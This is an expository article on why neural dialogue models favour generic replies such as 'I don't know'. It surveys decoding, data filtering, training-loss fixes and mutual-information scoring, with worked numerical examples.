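# Generic replies in neural dialogue models and mutual-information scoring

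## What generic replies are and how they were noticed

A generic reply is one that would fit almost any conversation, such as "I don't know", "I'm not sure" or "That's nice". Neural networks that learn to converse by predicting the next turn of recorded dialogue produce such replies much more often than they occur in the recordings. Researchers began to note this in 2015, when the first such chatbots appeared, and their papers also call the replies safe, dull, bland or universal. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah, 2020) connects them with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should be informative. One remedy, also from 2015, scores a reply by its mutual information with the conversation, which measures how much more likely the reply is given the conversation than without it.

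### The dialogue model

These chatbots are sequence-to-sequence models, networks that take in one string of words and output another. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) used this design for translation, with S for the source sentence and T for its translation. Dialogue researchers then trained the same kind of model on conversations, using S for the context (the message or the conversation so far) and T for the reply.

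The model has two halves. An encoder reads S one word at a time and turns it into a list of numbers that captures the gist. In Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), the example is that "Are you free tomorrow?" and "Does tomorrow work for you?" should come out as similar lists. A decoder starts from those numbers and writes T word by word. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on S and on the words of the reply so far. A special end marker counts as a word, so the decoder can also stop. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

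p(T|S) = p(t₁|S) × p(t₂|S, t₁) × … × p(t_N|S, t₁, …, t_{N−1})

Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the reply.

Training adjusts the network so that log p(T|S) rises, on average, over a large collection of recorded pairs. In a schematic example from *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015), one person says "ABC" and the other answers "WXYZ", and the network learns to give "WXYZ" a high probability after "ABC". Their larger collection was OpenSubtitles, a set of film subtitles, from which they took 62 million sentences for training. The files do not mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each line as a reply to the line before it, although it often is not.

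This objective does not account for whether a reply is interesting, true or useful. Vinyals and Le called it the wrong objective because people talk to exchange information over a longer stretch of conversation, which predicting the next turn does not capture. They were still pleasantly surprised at how well the model conversed.

### From probabilities to a reply

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and some procedure then has to pick one. Scoring every reply, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls exhaustive search, is infeasible because the 100,000-word vocabulary that Vinyals and Le used allows 10²⁵ five-word strings alone.

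Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step, feeds it back into the model, and repeats until the model produces the end marker. This takes little compute, but it can miss the most probable reply because a slightly less probable first word sometimes leads to a much more probable sentence.

Beam search keeps several unfinished replies at once. At each step, it extends each reply with every possible word and keeps the highest-scoring few. The number it keeps is called the beam size. Replies that reach the end marker move to a separate list, called the candidate list or N-best list. The system normally outputs the top candidate, but a different score can reorder the list first. These lists get long. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reports an average of 173 candidates per context with a beam size of 20, and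 its main experiments used a beam size of 200.

Sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than searching for the most probable reply. A word with probability 0.1 is drawn about one time in ten, and two runs on the same context usually give different replies.

### "I don't know" at the top of the list

Li and colleagues trained a model on 20 million pairs from OpenSubtitles and printed part of its candidate lists for three simple questions. The number beside each reply is its average log-probability per word. They chose the lower-ranked replies in the right-hand column by hand to show that the lists contained better replies.

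| Context | Top of the candidate list | Lower-ranked replies |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86) / I don't know! (−1.03) / Nothing. (−1.06) | I'm going home. (−1.09) / I'm talking to you. (−1.10) |
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91) / I don't know! (−0.92) / I don't know, sir. (−0.92) / Oh, my god! (−0.97) | My name is Robert. (−1.55) / My name is John. (−1.58) |
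| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79) / I'm fine. (−1.06) / I'm all right. (−1.17) / I'm not sure. (−1.17) | Twenty-five. (−1.64) / Five. (−1.66) / Eight. (−1.71) |

If the logarithms are natural, a score of −0.79 means that the words of "I don't know." had a typical probability of about 0.45 each, against 0.19 for "Twenty-five." These are per-word averages, and the two replies differ in length. The gap is smaller for the probabilities of whole replies, and it can even reverse, depending on whether the full stop and the end marker count as words. The question about the name gives a clearer comparison. "My name is Robert." is at least as long as "I don't know." and has a much worse average, so it is less probable both per word and as a whole.

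Some of the top candidates are not acceptable answers, such as "I'm fine" in reply to a question about someone's age and "Oh, my god!" in reply to a question about their name. Both are common lines in films, and the model scored them above every actual age or name in the table.

In the same work, 0.45% of sentences in the training subtitles contain "I don't know", which is already a lot for one phrase in such a varied collection. Four stock replies made up 32% of the model's output: "Oh my god", "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", and a line rejecting something as a bad idea. The first percentage counts a phrase within sentences, while the second counts four complete replies, only two of which contain that phrase. Their ratio is therefore not an exact measure of how much the model amplified its data, but correcting for this difference seems unlikely to close so large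 a gap.

A measure that Li and colleagues introduced, distinct-n, puts a number on the repetition. It is the number of different n-word sequences in a system's replies, divided by the total number of words generated. A system that answers three questions with "I don't know" has produced nine words, three of them different, so its distinct-1 is 3/9, or 0.33. It has produced two different word pairs, "I don't" and "don't know", so its distinct-2 is 2/9, or 0.22. On film dialogue the standard model scored 0.0056 and 0.0136. That is 56 different words, and 136 different pairs, for every 10,000 words of output. (The value depends on how much text goes in, among other flaws, so it is only good for comparing systems on the same test.)

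On Twitter conversations, the standard model reached a distinct-1 of 0.023. An older system, which treated replying as phrase-by-phrase translation, scored 0.098 on the same test. It was trained on about twice as much data, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not a factor of four.

The model used stock phrases more often as messages became more complicated. In samples that Li and colleagues drew at random, it answered "How are you doing?" with "I'm good, thanks." but answered both "I'm losing my grip." and a remark about an assignment with "I don't know what you are talking about".

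A hand-written rule banning "I don't know" is hard to complete because there is no natural limit to the variants it must cover. In *Neural Dialogue Generation*, the slides of a talk on the same work, Li lists the phrase with one, two and three exclamation marks, then "I have no idea", "I don't have a clue", "I haven't the faintest idea" and "How should I know?"

### The early reports

Sordoni, Galley and colleagues mentioned generic replies only briefly in the earliest of the 2015 papers, *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*. They had built what they believed was the first neural system for open-ended conversation and trained it on 4 million three-turn exchanges from Twitter. They wrote that its replies "tend to be generic or commonplace", though often plausible in context. For example, it answered an offer of support with "thank you, i appreciate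 it thank you". However, the neural network only re-scored candidate replies from a translation system or a search engine, so their observation doesn't show how much of the blandness came from the network.

Their main measure was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues had proposed for machine translation in *Bleu* (2002). BLEU measures what share of the words and short phrases in a system's output also occur in reference texts written by people. It penalizes brevity so that a system can't score well by writing very little. In dialogue, the reference is the reply that a person actually gave, and *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) notes that a reasonable reply may share no words with it. Sordoni and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting an average of 3.58 suitable references per context. Even so, on a scale that runs to 100, human replies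 scored only 6.08, against 3.21 for the translation system and 0.33 for replies picked at random.

Vinyals and Le, writing the same month, had a model that did generate its own replies. They complained that it gave "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers", but did not use the word "generic". In their transcripts, the model gave its birthday as July 20th and called Cleopatra "very regal", but it repeatedly answered questions about the purpose of emotions or the nature of morality with some form of "I don't know". They were more bothered by its inconsistency, as when it answered two differently worded questions about its job by saying first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor.

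Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) were, as far as they knew, the first to discuss the problem in detail, in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*. They trained networks on about 196,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts, after first training some of the networks on 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from subtitles. They then used beam search to find the most probable third turn. Some results were sensible, such as "i'll see you tomorrow" in reply to "well, i guess i'll be going now". But most were generic replies like "I don't know" or "I'm sorry", and a simpler network behaved the same way.

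Then they tried sampling, and the problem did not occur. The sampled replies contained a wide variety of topical words and often stayed on the subject. I think this is the most informative observation of the year, because it means the networks had given specific replies a fair amount of probability all along, and the search for the single most probable reply missed them. The results of Li and colleagues are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On Twitter, greedy decoding, which searches less thoroughly than a beam of 200, raised distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.032. They still did not treat sampling as the answer, because they thought it better to find the right objective and optimise it properly than to add noise to a wrong one.

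The same problem appeared in a commercial product in November 2015, when Google was about to launch Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. The early prototype tended to answer "I love you" to seemingly anything. According to Google Research, the system was doing what it had been trained to do. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so they were a "safe bet" whenever the right answer was unclear. The engineers removed the "I love you" suggestions by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply is in general, which is close to the mutual-information remedy.

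### Why the replies count as safe

In this literature, a "safe" reply is one that is unlikely to be wrong for the context. The term is unrelated to safety refusals, in which a chatbot declines a request because helping might cause harm. Such a refusal depends on what the user asked for, whereas a generic reply is much the same whatever the user said.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, tested how sensible people find such safe replies. They wrote a trivial program, GenericBot, that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged its replies in a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations and rated 70% of the replies sensible. DialoGPT, a neural chatbot, scored only 62%, although it is plainly more human-like than GenericBot.

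The ranking changed when the workers also had to say whether a sensible reply was specific to its context. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The workers judged none of GenericBot's replies to be specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's.

Human judges can prefer the blander system when they see one exchange at a time. In *Generative Deep Neural Networks for Dialogue*, Serban, Charlin and colleagues (2016) showed people short Twitter conversations with two possible replies, one from a plain network and one from a network designed for more varied output. Judges preferred the plain network's reply in 42.5% of comparisons and the other network's in 32.3%, and the rest were ties. The researchers attributed this to the plain network's very generic replies,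 which are reasonable in many contexts but would make a user lose interest over a whole conversation. When the conversations were longer, the judges preferred the more varied network. Li and colleagues had similarly noted about their own samples that one "I don't know" might go unnoticed in a natural conversation, but a system that always answers that way will seem uncooperative.

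## Why likelihood picks the generic reply

Researchers have blamed generic replies on four parts of a dialogue system: the rule that picks the reply, the conversations in the training data, the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes), and the settings of the training run. Each diagnosis implies a different repair. Developers can replace a bad picking rule without retraining the model, but a better rule does little for a model that has learned the wrong probabilities. All four diagnoses concern models that learn only to predict the next turn. Training on human preferences became another cause in later assistants.

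### Picking the single likeliest reply

Suppose someone asks "How old are you?" and the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.05. It gives each of the forty ages from "Eighteen" to "Fifty-seven" a probability of 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.15 thinly over other replies. The ages together have a probability of 40 × 0.02 = 0.80, sixteen times that of "I don't know". But each individual age is much less likely than "I don't know", so a search for the most likely reply returns "I don't know" every time.

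Sampling from the same model would produce an age in about 80 draws out of 100 and "I don't know" in about 5. If one person in twenty really does give that reply, the model's probabilities are right, and "I don't know" comes out 100% of the time only because the picking rule always takes the single most likely reply.

Each age is less likely than "I don't know" because the 0.80 probability is divided among the ages. Differences in wording divide it further, since "Twenty-five" and "I'm twenty-five" count as separate replies although they mean the same thing. If a question had only one good answer, that answer could have the whole 0.80 and easily be the most likely reply. "I don't know" has variants too, but people use that exact string after thousands of different questions, so it gets a small share of the probability for almost every question.

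A less thorough search can avoid the generic reply by accident. If all forty age replies begin with "I'm", that first word has a probability of 0.80. Greedy decoding picks it and then has to finish with an age, although the finished reply has a probability of only 0.02. A wide beam also keeps "I don't know" as a candidate, which scores higher. This may be part of why greedy decoding gave Li and colleagues more varied replies on Twitter than a beam of 200 did.

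In 2015, Serban and colleagues saw mostly generic replies from beam search and varied ones from sampling, as expected from the example. They reported this in a few sentences, without counts. Eikema and Aziz (2020) ran a more careful test on translation in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, training models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. They compared human translations, samples from the model and beam-search output on length, word frequencies and word order. The samples resembled the human translations fairly closely on most of these measures. Beam-search output differed from the human translations on nearly all of them, usually because it was shorter. The same model produced both kinds of output, so the search must have introduced the difference.

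Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On held-out sentences from the training collection, the total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the language pair. The model therefore usually gives even the most likely translation a low probability. They call this translation "essentially arbitrary" and argue that its faults can't be attributed with any certainty to the model or to how it was trained.

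Dialogue models, though, return the same few phrases again and again, so their likeliest reply isn't quite arbitrary. An arbitrary one would be specific at least some of the time. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a work on applying pretrained models, reaches the same conclusion about sampling but looks for what makes the likeliest output bad, beyond its small share of the probability. In the age example, the likeliest output is bad because specific replies split their probability and generic ones mostly don't.

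Adiwardana and colleagues used sampling for their own chatbot, Meena, which has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 867 million context-reply pairs. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?", the ten best replies from beam search were all variants of "Why don't you like the ocean?" or "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, a childhood in the desert and a degree in marine biology. The beam-search replies mostly echo the question, but they are about the ocean, so a stronger model's most likely reply can be dull without being generic in the strict sense.

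Meena draws twenty replies at a temperature of 0.88, which tilts the draw slightly towards common words, and outputs the most probable reply. Adiwardana and colleagues stress that this works only if the model predicts conversation well, because a weak model's samples contain too much nonsense. Choosing the most probable sample also brings back some of the bias towards generic replies. With the probabilities in the age example, twenty draws without the temperature adjustment include "I don't know" at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and it is then chosen because it is more probable than any single age. If the probability of "I don't know" were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the chance of drawing it at least once would be about 10%.

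In one experiment, however, better search led to higher-rated conversations. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, compared greedy decoding with two kinds of beam search and had people chat with each version for at least five turns. Their beam size was only 5, chosen because smaller beams had worked better in early trials, and they blocked replies that repeated a phrase. They also gave the model a short invented biography with lines such as "I have two dogs", which settled many questions that would otherwise have had dozens of possible answers. The experiment is good evidence that a modest search can beat a greedy one, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the most likely reply.

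### Many replies to one context, many contexts for one reply

The model's probabilities in the age example come from its training conversations. In these, one context has many acceptable replies, so each specific reply gets only a small share of the probability. The same generic reply also follows many different contexts, so it gets a share in each of them. Both patterns are much weaker in translation, and the problem is much less severe in translation models of the same design.

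Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tried to reproduce the problem in a translation system. In a dataset of 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, they shuffled some of the German sentences so that they no longer matched the English, and kept everything else the same. They then measured the output's length and its entropy, which here means how widely the output spreads over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the system keeps using the same words.

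| Training data | Output length, relative to human text | Entropy of the output | Entropy of human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81.3% | 7.92 | 8.91 |
| Translation, not shuffled | 98.9% | 9.98 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9% | 9.81 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6% | 9.66 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6% | 9.39 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0% | 4.46 | 10.2 |

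The output became shorter and more repetitive with each increase in shuffling. With three quarters of the pairs shuffled, entropy fell about as far below human text as it does in dialogue, but length fell much less. When all the pairs are shuffled, the English sentence gives no information about the German one, so the model can only learn what German sentences look like in general.

However, shuffling only crudely imitates conversation, because it matches a sentence with a wrong counterpart, while a dialogue context has many suitable replies. Wei and colleagues therefore claim only that loose pairing could be one cause of generic replies. Their explanation also implies that more context should help, because fewer replies are plausible in a longer conversation.

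If loose pairs cause the problem, removing them from the training data should reduce it. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, did this automatically. For each reply T, they looked at all the contexts S that it follows in the data and computed

H(T) = −Σ p(S|T) log₂ p(S|T)

where p(S|T) is the share of T's occurrences that follow S. A reply that always follows the same context has an entropy of 0. If it follows two different contexts once each, the entropy is 1 bit, and with eight contexts it is 3 bits. They scored each context in the same way by the replies that follow it. "What did you do today?" gets a high score and "What color is the sky?" a low one.

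Csaky and colleagues mainly used DailyDialog, a collection of 13,000 everyday English conversations. About 87% of its utterances have an entropy of 0, mainly because they occur only once, and the highest values are around 7 bits. They removed every pair whose reply scored above 1 bit, which made up 6.98% of the data. Removing pairs with a high-entropy context instead took out 5.64%, and removing both kinds took out 12.2%. The utterances with the highest scores were the generic ones they had hoped to remove.

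They judged the resulting models by 17 automatic measures. The best version, filtering by reply, beat the unfiltered model on 16 of them. The average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words, and single-word overlap with the human reply rose from 0.142 to 0.161. The gain was mostly on measures other than distinct-1 and distinct-2, which track repetition most directly. Distinct-1 was the one measure that got worse, falling from 0.0290 to 0.0266, and distinct-2 hardly moved (0.149 to 0.150).

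Filtering by context made most measures slightly worse when Csaky and colleagues stopped training at the usual point, where the loss on held-out conversations is lowest. They had expected replies that fit many contexts to be the smaller problem for training, but their results suggest that such replies are the larger one.

The gains were smaller on film scripts and Twitter. On Twitter, replies picked at random from the training data outscored all the trained models on some measures, which casts doubt on what those measures are worth. Nobody rated the replies by hand in this study. (It used greedy decoding throughout, because beam search did worse on every measure.)

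They also tried grouping utterances by meaning before computing the entropy, so that "Hi Craig! How are you?" and "Hi Nancy. How are you doing?" would count as one. This should catch more generic material, since exact matching misses small variations. It worked less well, apparently because the grouping was noisy. One group contained more than 5,000 unrelated utterances.

### The training loss

The training loss, −log p(T|S), counts every token of the reply equally. Serban and colleagues pointed out that most of the tokens in their film scripts were punctuation marks and pronouns, so these dominate training, and the words that carry the topic contribute little.

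Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, turned this kind of suspicion into a derivation. Let W be the set of words in the reply, without their order. The reply determines W, so the loss splits exactly into two parts:

−log p(T|S) = −log p(W|S) − log p(T|W, S)

The first part is the cost of choosing the words, and the second is the cost of putting them in order.

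Their example for word choice is the message "I would add Metropolis to the list", about the film, which has six recorded replies. One praises the film, one mentions its background art, one comments on the director and one asks whether it is based on a book. Words like "I", "is" and "film" recur across the replies, while "background", "director" and "book" occur once each. The model does best across all six by giving each word probability in proportion to its frequency, which favours common words. If a context has K equally good replies, their average probability can't exceed 1/K. In translation K is close to 1, so this limit hardly matters.

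For the ordering, Bayes' rule gives

log p(T|W, S) = log p(T|W) + log p(S|T) − log p(S|W)

The first term on the right measures how natural the sentence is, given its words, and doesn't involve the context. The other two compare how well the finished reply predicts the context with how well its words alone predict it. Wu and colleagues argue that for a specific reply the whole expression reduces to a quantity that depends on p(T|W) and K but not on the context's content. Training then mainly teaches the model to form grammatical sentences from the words it has chosen.

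The argument makes two strong assumptions, that the words of a reply are independent choices and that generic replies take nearly all the probability among the sentences that a given set of words can form. It also can't show that the loss rewards a model for giving a generic reply more than its real share of probability, because with enough data the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. In the age example, those are 0.05 for "I don't know" and 0.02 for each age. The decomposition is better read as explaining why a limited model with limited data learns common words and grammar easily but learns the connection to the context late or badly.

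Wu and colleagues proposed to strengthen that connection with an extra term in the loss:

loss = −log p(T|S) + λ · max{0, log p(T⁻|S) − log p(T|S) + γ}

Here T⁻ is a reply drawn at random from the whole training set. The extra term is zero if the real reply is more probable than the random one by a margin of γ, and otherwise it pushes the two apart. Generic replies are common, so they turn up often as T⁻, and the model learns to score them lower. The weight λ was 0.1. The margin γ was 0.18, which requires the real reply to be about 20% more probable. (The paper prints the conditions for the two gradients the wrong way round, but the formula itself is clear.)

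Wu and colleagues trained on about 6 million pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network, and three annotators labelled replies to 100 test messages. The share of informative replies rose from 27.0% to 36.4%, while usable but uninformative replies fell from 20.5% to 15.4% and unusable ones from 52.5% to 48.2%. Training took twice as long. Re-ranking the ordinary model's candidates by mutual information raised the informative share only to 28.2%, so they concluded that the fundamental cause of generic replies lies in learning rather than search.

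The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Re-ranking can only promote replies already on the candidate list, and here the list came from a beam of 10, compared with 200 in the main experiments of Li and colleagues. A successful change to the loss also doesn't prove that the old loss caused the generic replies. A model that has learned to score common replies lower will give fewer of them under any rule for picking replies, even if the original rule was the cause.

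Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, kept the loss function but multiplied each training pair's loss by a weight. The weight falls as a reply becomes more frequent in the data and as its length departs from the average. For example, among the replies to "It's pretty good to be single", "I think so" gets a weight of 0.149, while a remark about the loneliness of being single for 23 years gets the full 1.0. On 7 million Chinese pairs, the weighting raised the share of replies that annotators found acceptable from 42% to 55%. In 100,000 test replies, "I don't know, either" fell from 3,296 occurrences to 847.

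Liu and colleagues also tested the two weights separately. Weighting by length alone raised acceptance to 51%, but weighting by frequency alone left it at 42%, the same as no weighting. Only about 0.5% of the replies occurred often enough for the frequency weight to affect them. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving less weight to very short and very long replies, which doesn't fit well with the original idea that frequent replies dominate the loss. They also tried keeping one random reply for each context. Acceptance stayed at 42%, so repeated contexts don't seem to be the main problem either, although this test also discarded a lot of training data.

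Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, left training alone and changed the score that beam search maximises:

score = log p(T|S) + α · (similarity of topic) + β · (similarity of meaning)

Both similarities compare the reply with the context and give little weight to function words such as "the" and "you", which likelihood favours. Crowd workers agreed that 53.3% of the resulting replies added new information, compared with 43.4% for a system that re-ranked by mutual information. The two systems' replies were about equally plausible (44.8% and 45.9%), but the new system also used the same re-ranking as a last step, with a beam of 200. With a beam of 10 and no re-ranking, its replies added just as much information, but only 35.4% were plausible. The similarity terms added content, but the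 larger beam and re-ranking were needed to keep the replies plausible. This result bears on the cause of generic replies because a new score produced richer replies from a model trained on the ordinary loss.

### A poorly tuned model

A simpler possibility is that many of these models were badly trained. Khayrallah and Sedoc tested this with a measure they call Relative Utterance Quantity, the percentage of contexts for which a model scores the real reply above "I don't know." The score is the average log-probability per token, which reduces the effect of length. They computed the measure mainly on the training data because they reasoned that a model should give high scores to replies it has already seen.

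The baseline was a network trained on DailyDialog with settings taken from a translation benchmark. It scored the real reply above "I don't know." for only 28.5% of its own training contexts. Filtering the data by entropy to remove generic replies raised this to 37.9%, so "I don't know." still scored higher most of the time.

They then searched widely over the training settings and picked the model whose output overlapped most with several human replies per context. The settings included the vocabulary, the learning rate and two standard methods to prevent memorising the data. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and label smoothing trains the model to give some probability to words other than the recorded one. The best model scored 95.3%. The table also gives the results on new contexts and average ratings from crowd workers, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 100 test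 contexts.

| | Real reply wins, training data | Real reply wins, new contexts | Fluency | Coherence | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | – | – | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Baseline | 28.5% | 12.2% | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Baseline, tuned | 95.3% | 35.7% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data | 37.9% | 15.5% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data, tuned | 89.2% | 30.7% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

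Filtering made the replies more interesting, especially after tuning, but less fluent and less coherent. When the workers compared two replies directly, they chose the models trained on unfiltered data somewhat more often, by 41.6% to 37.0% before tuning and 42.4% to 38.5% after. The original filtering study had no human judgements, and its 17 automatic measures were more favourable to filtering than these results.

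Much of the jump to 95.3% is probably memorisation. The tuned model used no ordinary dropout, while the baseline used a rate of 0.4, and DailyDialog is small enough for a network to memorise much of it. On new contexts, "I don't know." still beat the real reply almost two times out of three. People barely noticed the difference between the models in direct comparisons, where 36.5% of the votes went to the tuned model, 36.3% went to the baseline, and the rest were ties.

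The search also gives at most mild support to a suggestion by Jiang and de Rijke (2018) in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*. They plotted a model's word probabilities as it wrote a reply and saw the top probability rise with each word. They called this over-confidence and proposed label smoothing, or a penalty on very confident predictions, as a remedy, but tested neither. Khayrallah and Sedoc found label smoothing helpful, and their best model used twice as much of it as the baseline, but several other settings changed at the same time.

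Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that a model has a fundamental fault if it scores "I don't know" above a better reply, and that developers should fix this before decoding. This is fair for contexts the model has already seen. The tuned model minimised the same kind of loss as the baseline and almost always ranked the real reply first, so next-turn prediction alone doesn't make a model rank "I don't know" first.

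On new contexts, however, even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities can score low. In the age example, it would still rank "I don't know" above every single age, so it would fail a comparison of whole-reply probabilities whenever the recorded answer was an age. Averaging per token changes the numbers but doesn't stop the ages from splitting their probability. The tuning results substantially weaken the claim that the training loss is at fault, and they show that some published baselines may have been worse than necessary. They do much less to weaken the claim that likelihood is the wrong score for choosing a reply, because better tuning can't stop forty good answers from dividing their probability.

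## Mutual information between a context and a reply

Mutual information offsets the advantage that likelihood gives to "I don't know" by discounting each reply for how common it is in general.

### Definition

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a context S and a reply T is

PMI(S, T) = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

Here p(T) is the prior probability of the reply, which is its probability when the context is unknown. PMI is positive if the context makes the reply more likely, negative if it makes the reply less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in the reply's probability.

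Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, give an example from an experiment in which people read a cue word and wrote the first word that came to mind. After SHOVE, 94% wrote PUSH, although PUSH makes up only 0.05% of the responses to all cues. The cue makes the response 1,880 times as likely, a PMI of 7.54 nats. In another of their datasets, 92% of annotators agreed that "A boy walks on water" contradicts "a boy walks through the water", but the PMI is only 1.53 nats because "contradiction" is a common label, with a prior probability of 0.199.

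Mutual information, without "pointwise", is the average PMI over all pairs, with each pair counted as often as it occurs:

I(S; T) = Σ p(S, T) × PMI(S, T)

A single pair can have a negative PMI, but the average is never below zero. The names are easy to mix up because Robert Fano called the pointwise quantity "mutual information" when he introduced it in 1961, and Li and colleagues still call it "(pairwise) mutual information".

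PMI is symmetric. The probability of the pair, p(S, T), equals both p(S) × p(T|S) and p(T) × p(S|T), so

PMI(S, T) = log p(S|T) − log p(S)

If a question makes a reply 40 times as likely, then seeing the reply makes that question 40 times as likely too.

### The origin in speech recognition

Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1986), in *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition*, proposed maximum mutual information (MMI) as a way to train speech recognisers. Such a recogniser combines an acoustic model, p(audio|words), with a language model, p(words). Likelihood training adjusts the acoustic model until the correct transcription makes the recording probable, and pays no attention to competing transcriptions. MMI training, as Woodland and Povey describe it in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition*, maximises

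log p(audio|correct words) − log p(audio)

where p(audio) adds up the contributions of all the word sequences that the recogniser allows. The acoustic model therefore has to make the recording probable under the correct words and improbable under the others. With 265 hours of telephone conversations, this cut the share of wrong words from 44.4% to 41.8% on one test set and from 45.6% to 42.9% on another.

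Dialogue researchers adopted the criterion but use it differently. In speech training, the correct words are known and the language model is fixed, so p(words) is constant and maximising mutual information just raises p(words|audio). The equivalent in dialogue is p(T|S), which an ordinary dialogue model is already trained to raise. The criterion makes a difference only when a system uses it to choose between replies, because each reply has its own p(T). Li and colleagues trained their models by likelihood and used mutual information only at test time, partly so that they could change the strength of the penalty on common replies without retraining.

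### Two forms of the score

Li and colleagues put a weight, λ (lambda), on the prior probability. The system picks the reply with the highest value of

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

At λ = 0 the score is the log-likelihood, and at λ = 1 it is PMI. In between, it is a weighted average of the two, (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ PMI(S, T).

The second form replaces the prior probability of the reply with a backward model, p(S|T). Bayes' rule, in logarithms, gives

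log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Putting this into the score gives

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T) = (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term contains only the context. All the candidates answer the same context, so the term changes all their scores by the same amount and can't affect their order. Without it, the score is

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The first form is called MMI-antiLM because it subtracts a language model's score, and the second is called MMI-bidi because it predicts in both directions. The backward term in MMI-bidi measures how well one could guess the context from the reply alone. The reply "Twenty-five" suggests a question about an age or another number, while "I don't know" could follow almost any question.

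(The term log p(S) does matter for comparing scores between contexts. A rare context has a low log p(S|T) even with a fitting reply, simply because it is hard to guess.)

### Three replies to one question

Suppose a model has three candidate replies to "How old are you?". The first two have the same probabilities given the question as in the earlier age example, and the third is a garbled string that hardly anyone would write.

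| Reply | Probability after the question | Prior probability | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.04 | **−3.00** | −1.39 | 0.22 |
| "Twenty-five" | 0.02 | 0.0005 | −3.91 | **−0.11** | 3.69 |
| Garbled string | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | −11.51 | −3.45 | **4.61** |

The generic reply "I don't know" scores highest at λ = 0, "Twenty-five" at λ = 0.5 and the garbled string at λ = 1. The weight λ sets how much a reply's rarity in general makes up for its improbability in this context. "Twenty-five" is 80 times rarer than "I don't know" in general but only 2.5 times less probable after the question, so it overtakes "I don't know" where 80^λ = 2.5, at λ = log 2.5 / log 80, or about 0.21. The garbled string is 5,000 times rarer than "Twenty-five" in general and 2,000 times less probable after the question, so it overtakes "Twenty-five"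 at λ = log 2000 / log 5000, or about 0.89.

Woodrow and Piech describe a guessing game that shows why pure PMI picks the garbled string. A player has to find the real reply to a question hidden among replies drawn at random from all conversations. A perfect player gives each reply a probability proportional to p(T|S)/p(T). For the three candidates these ratios are 1.25, 40 and 100, so the player puts about 1% on "I don't know", 28% on "Twenty-five" and 71% on the garbled string. This makes sense in the game because a random draw would produce that string only once in ten million times, so its presence is strong evidence that it was the real reply. But a chatbot has to choose what to write, so it matters that people almost never answer the question this way.

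PMI also limits how high a common reply can score. A probability can't exceed 1, so PMI can't exceed −log p(T). Even if everyone answered a question with "I don't know", the ratio for that reply would be only 1/0.04, or 25. If 99% of people answer that way and one in a thousand gives a reply with a prior probability of 0.00002, the rare reply has a ratio of 50 and ranks above "I don't know" at λ = 1.

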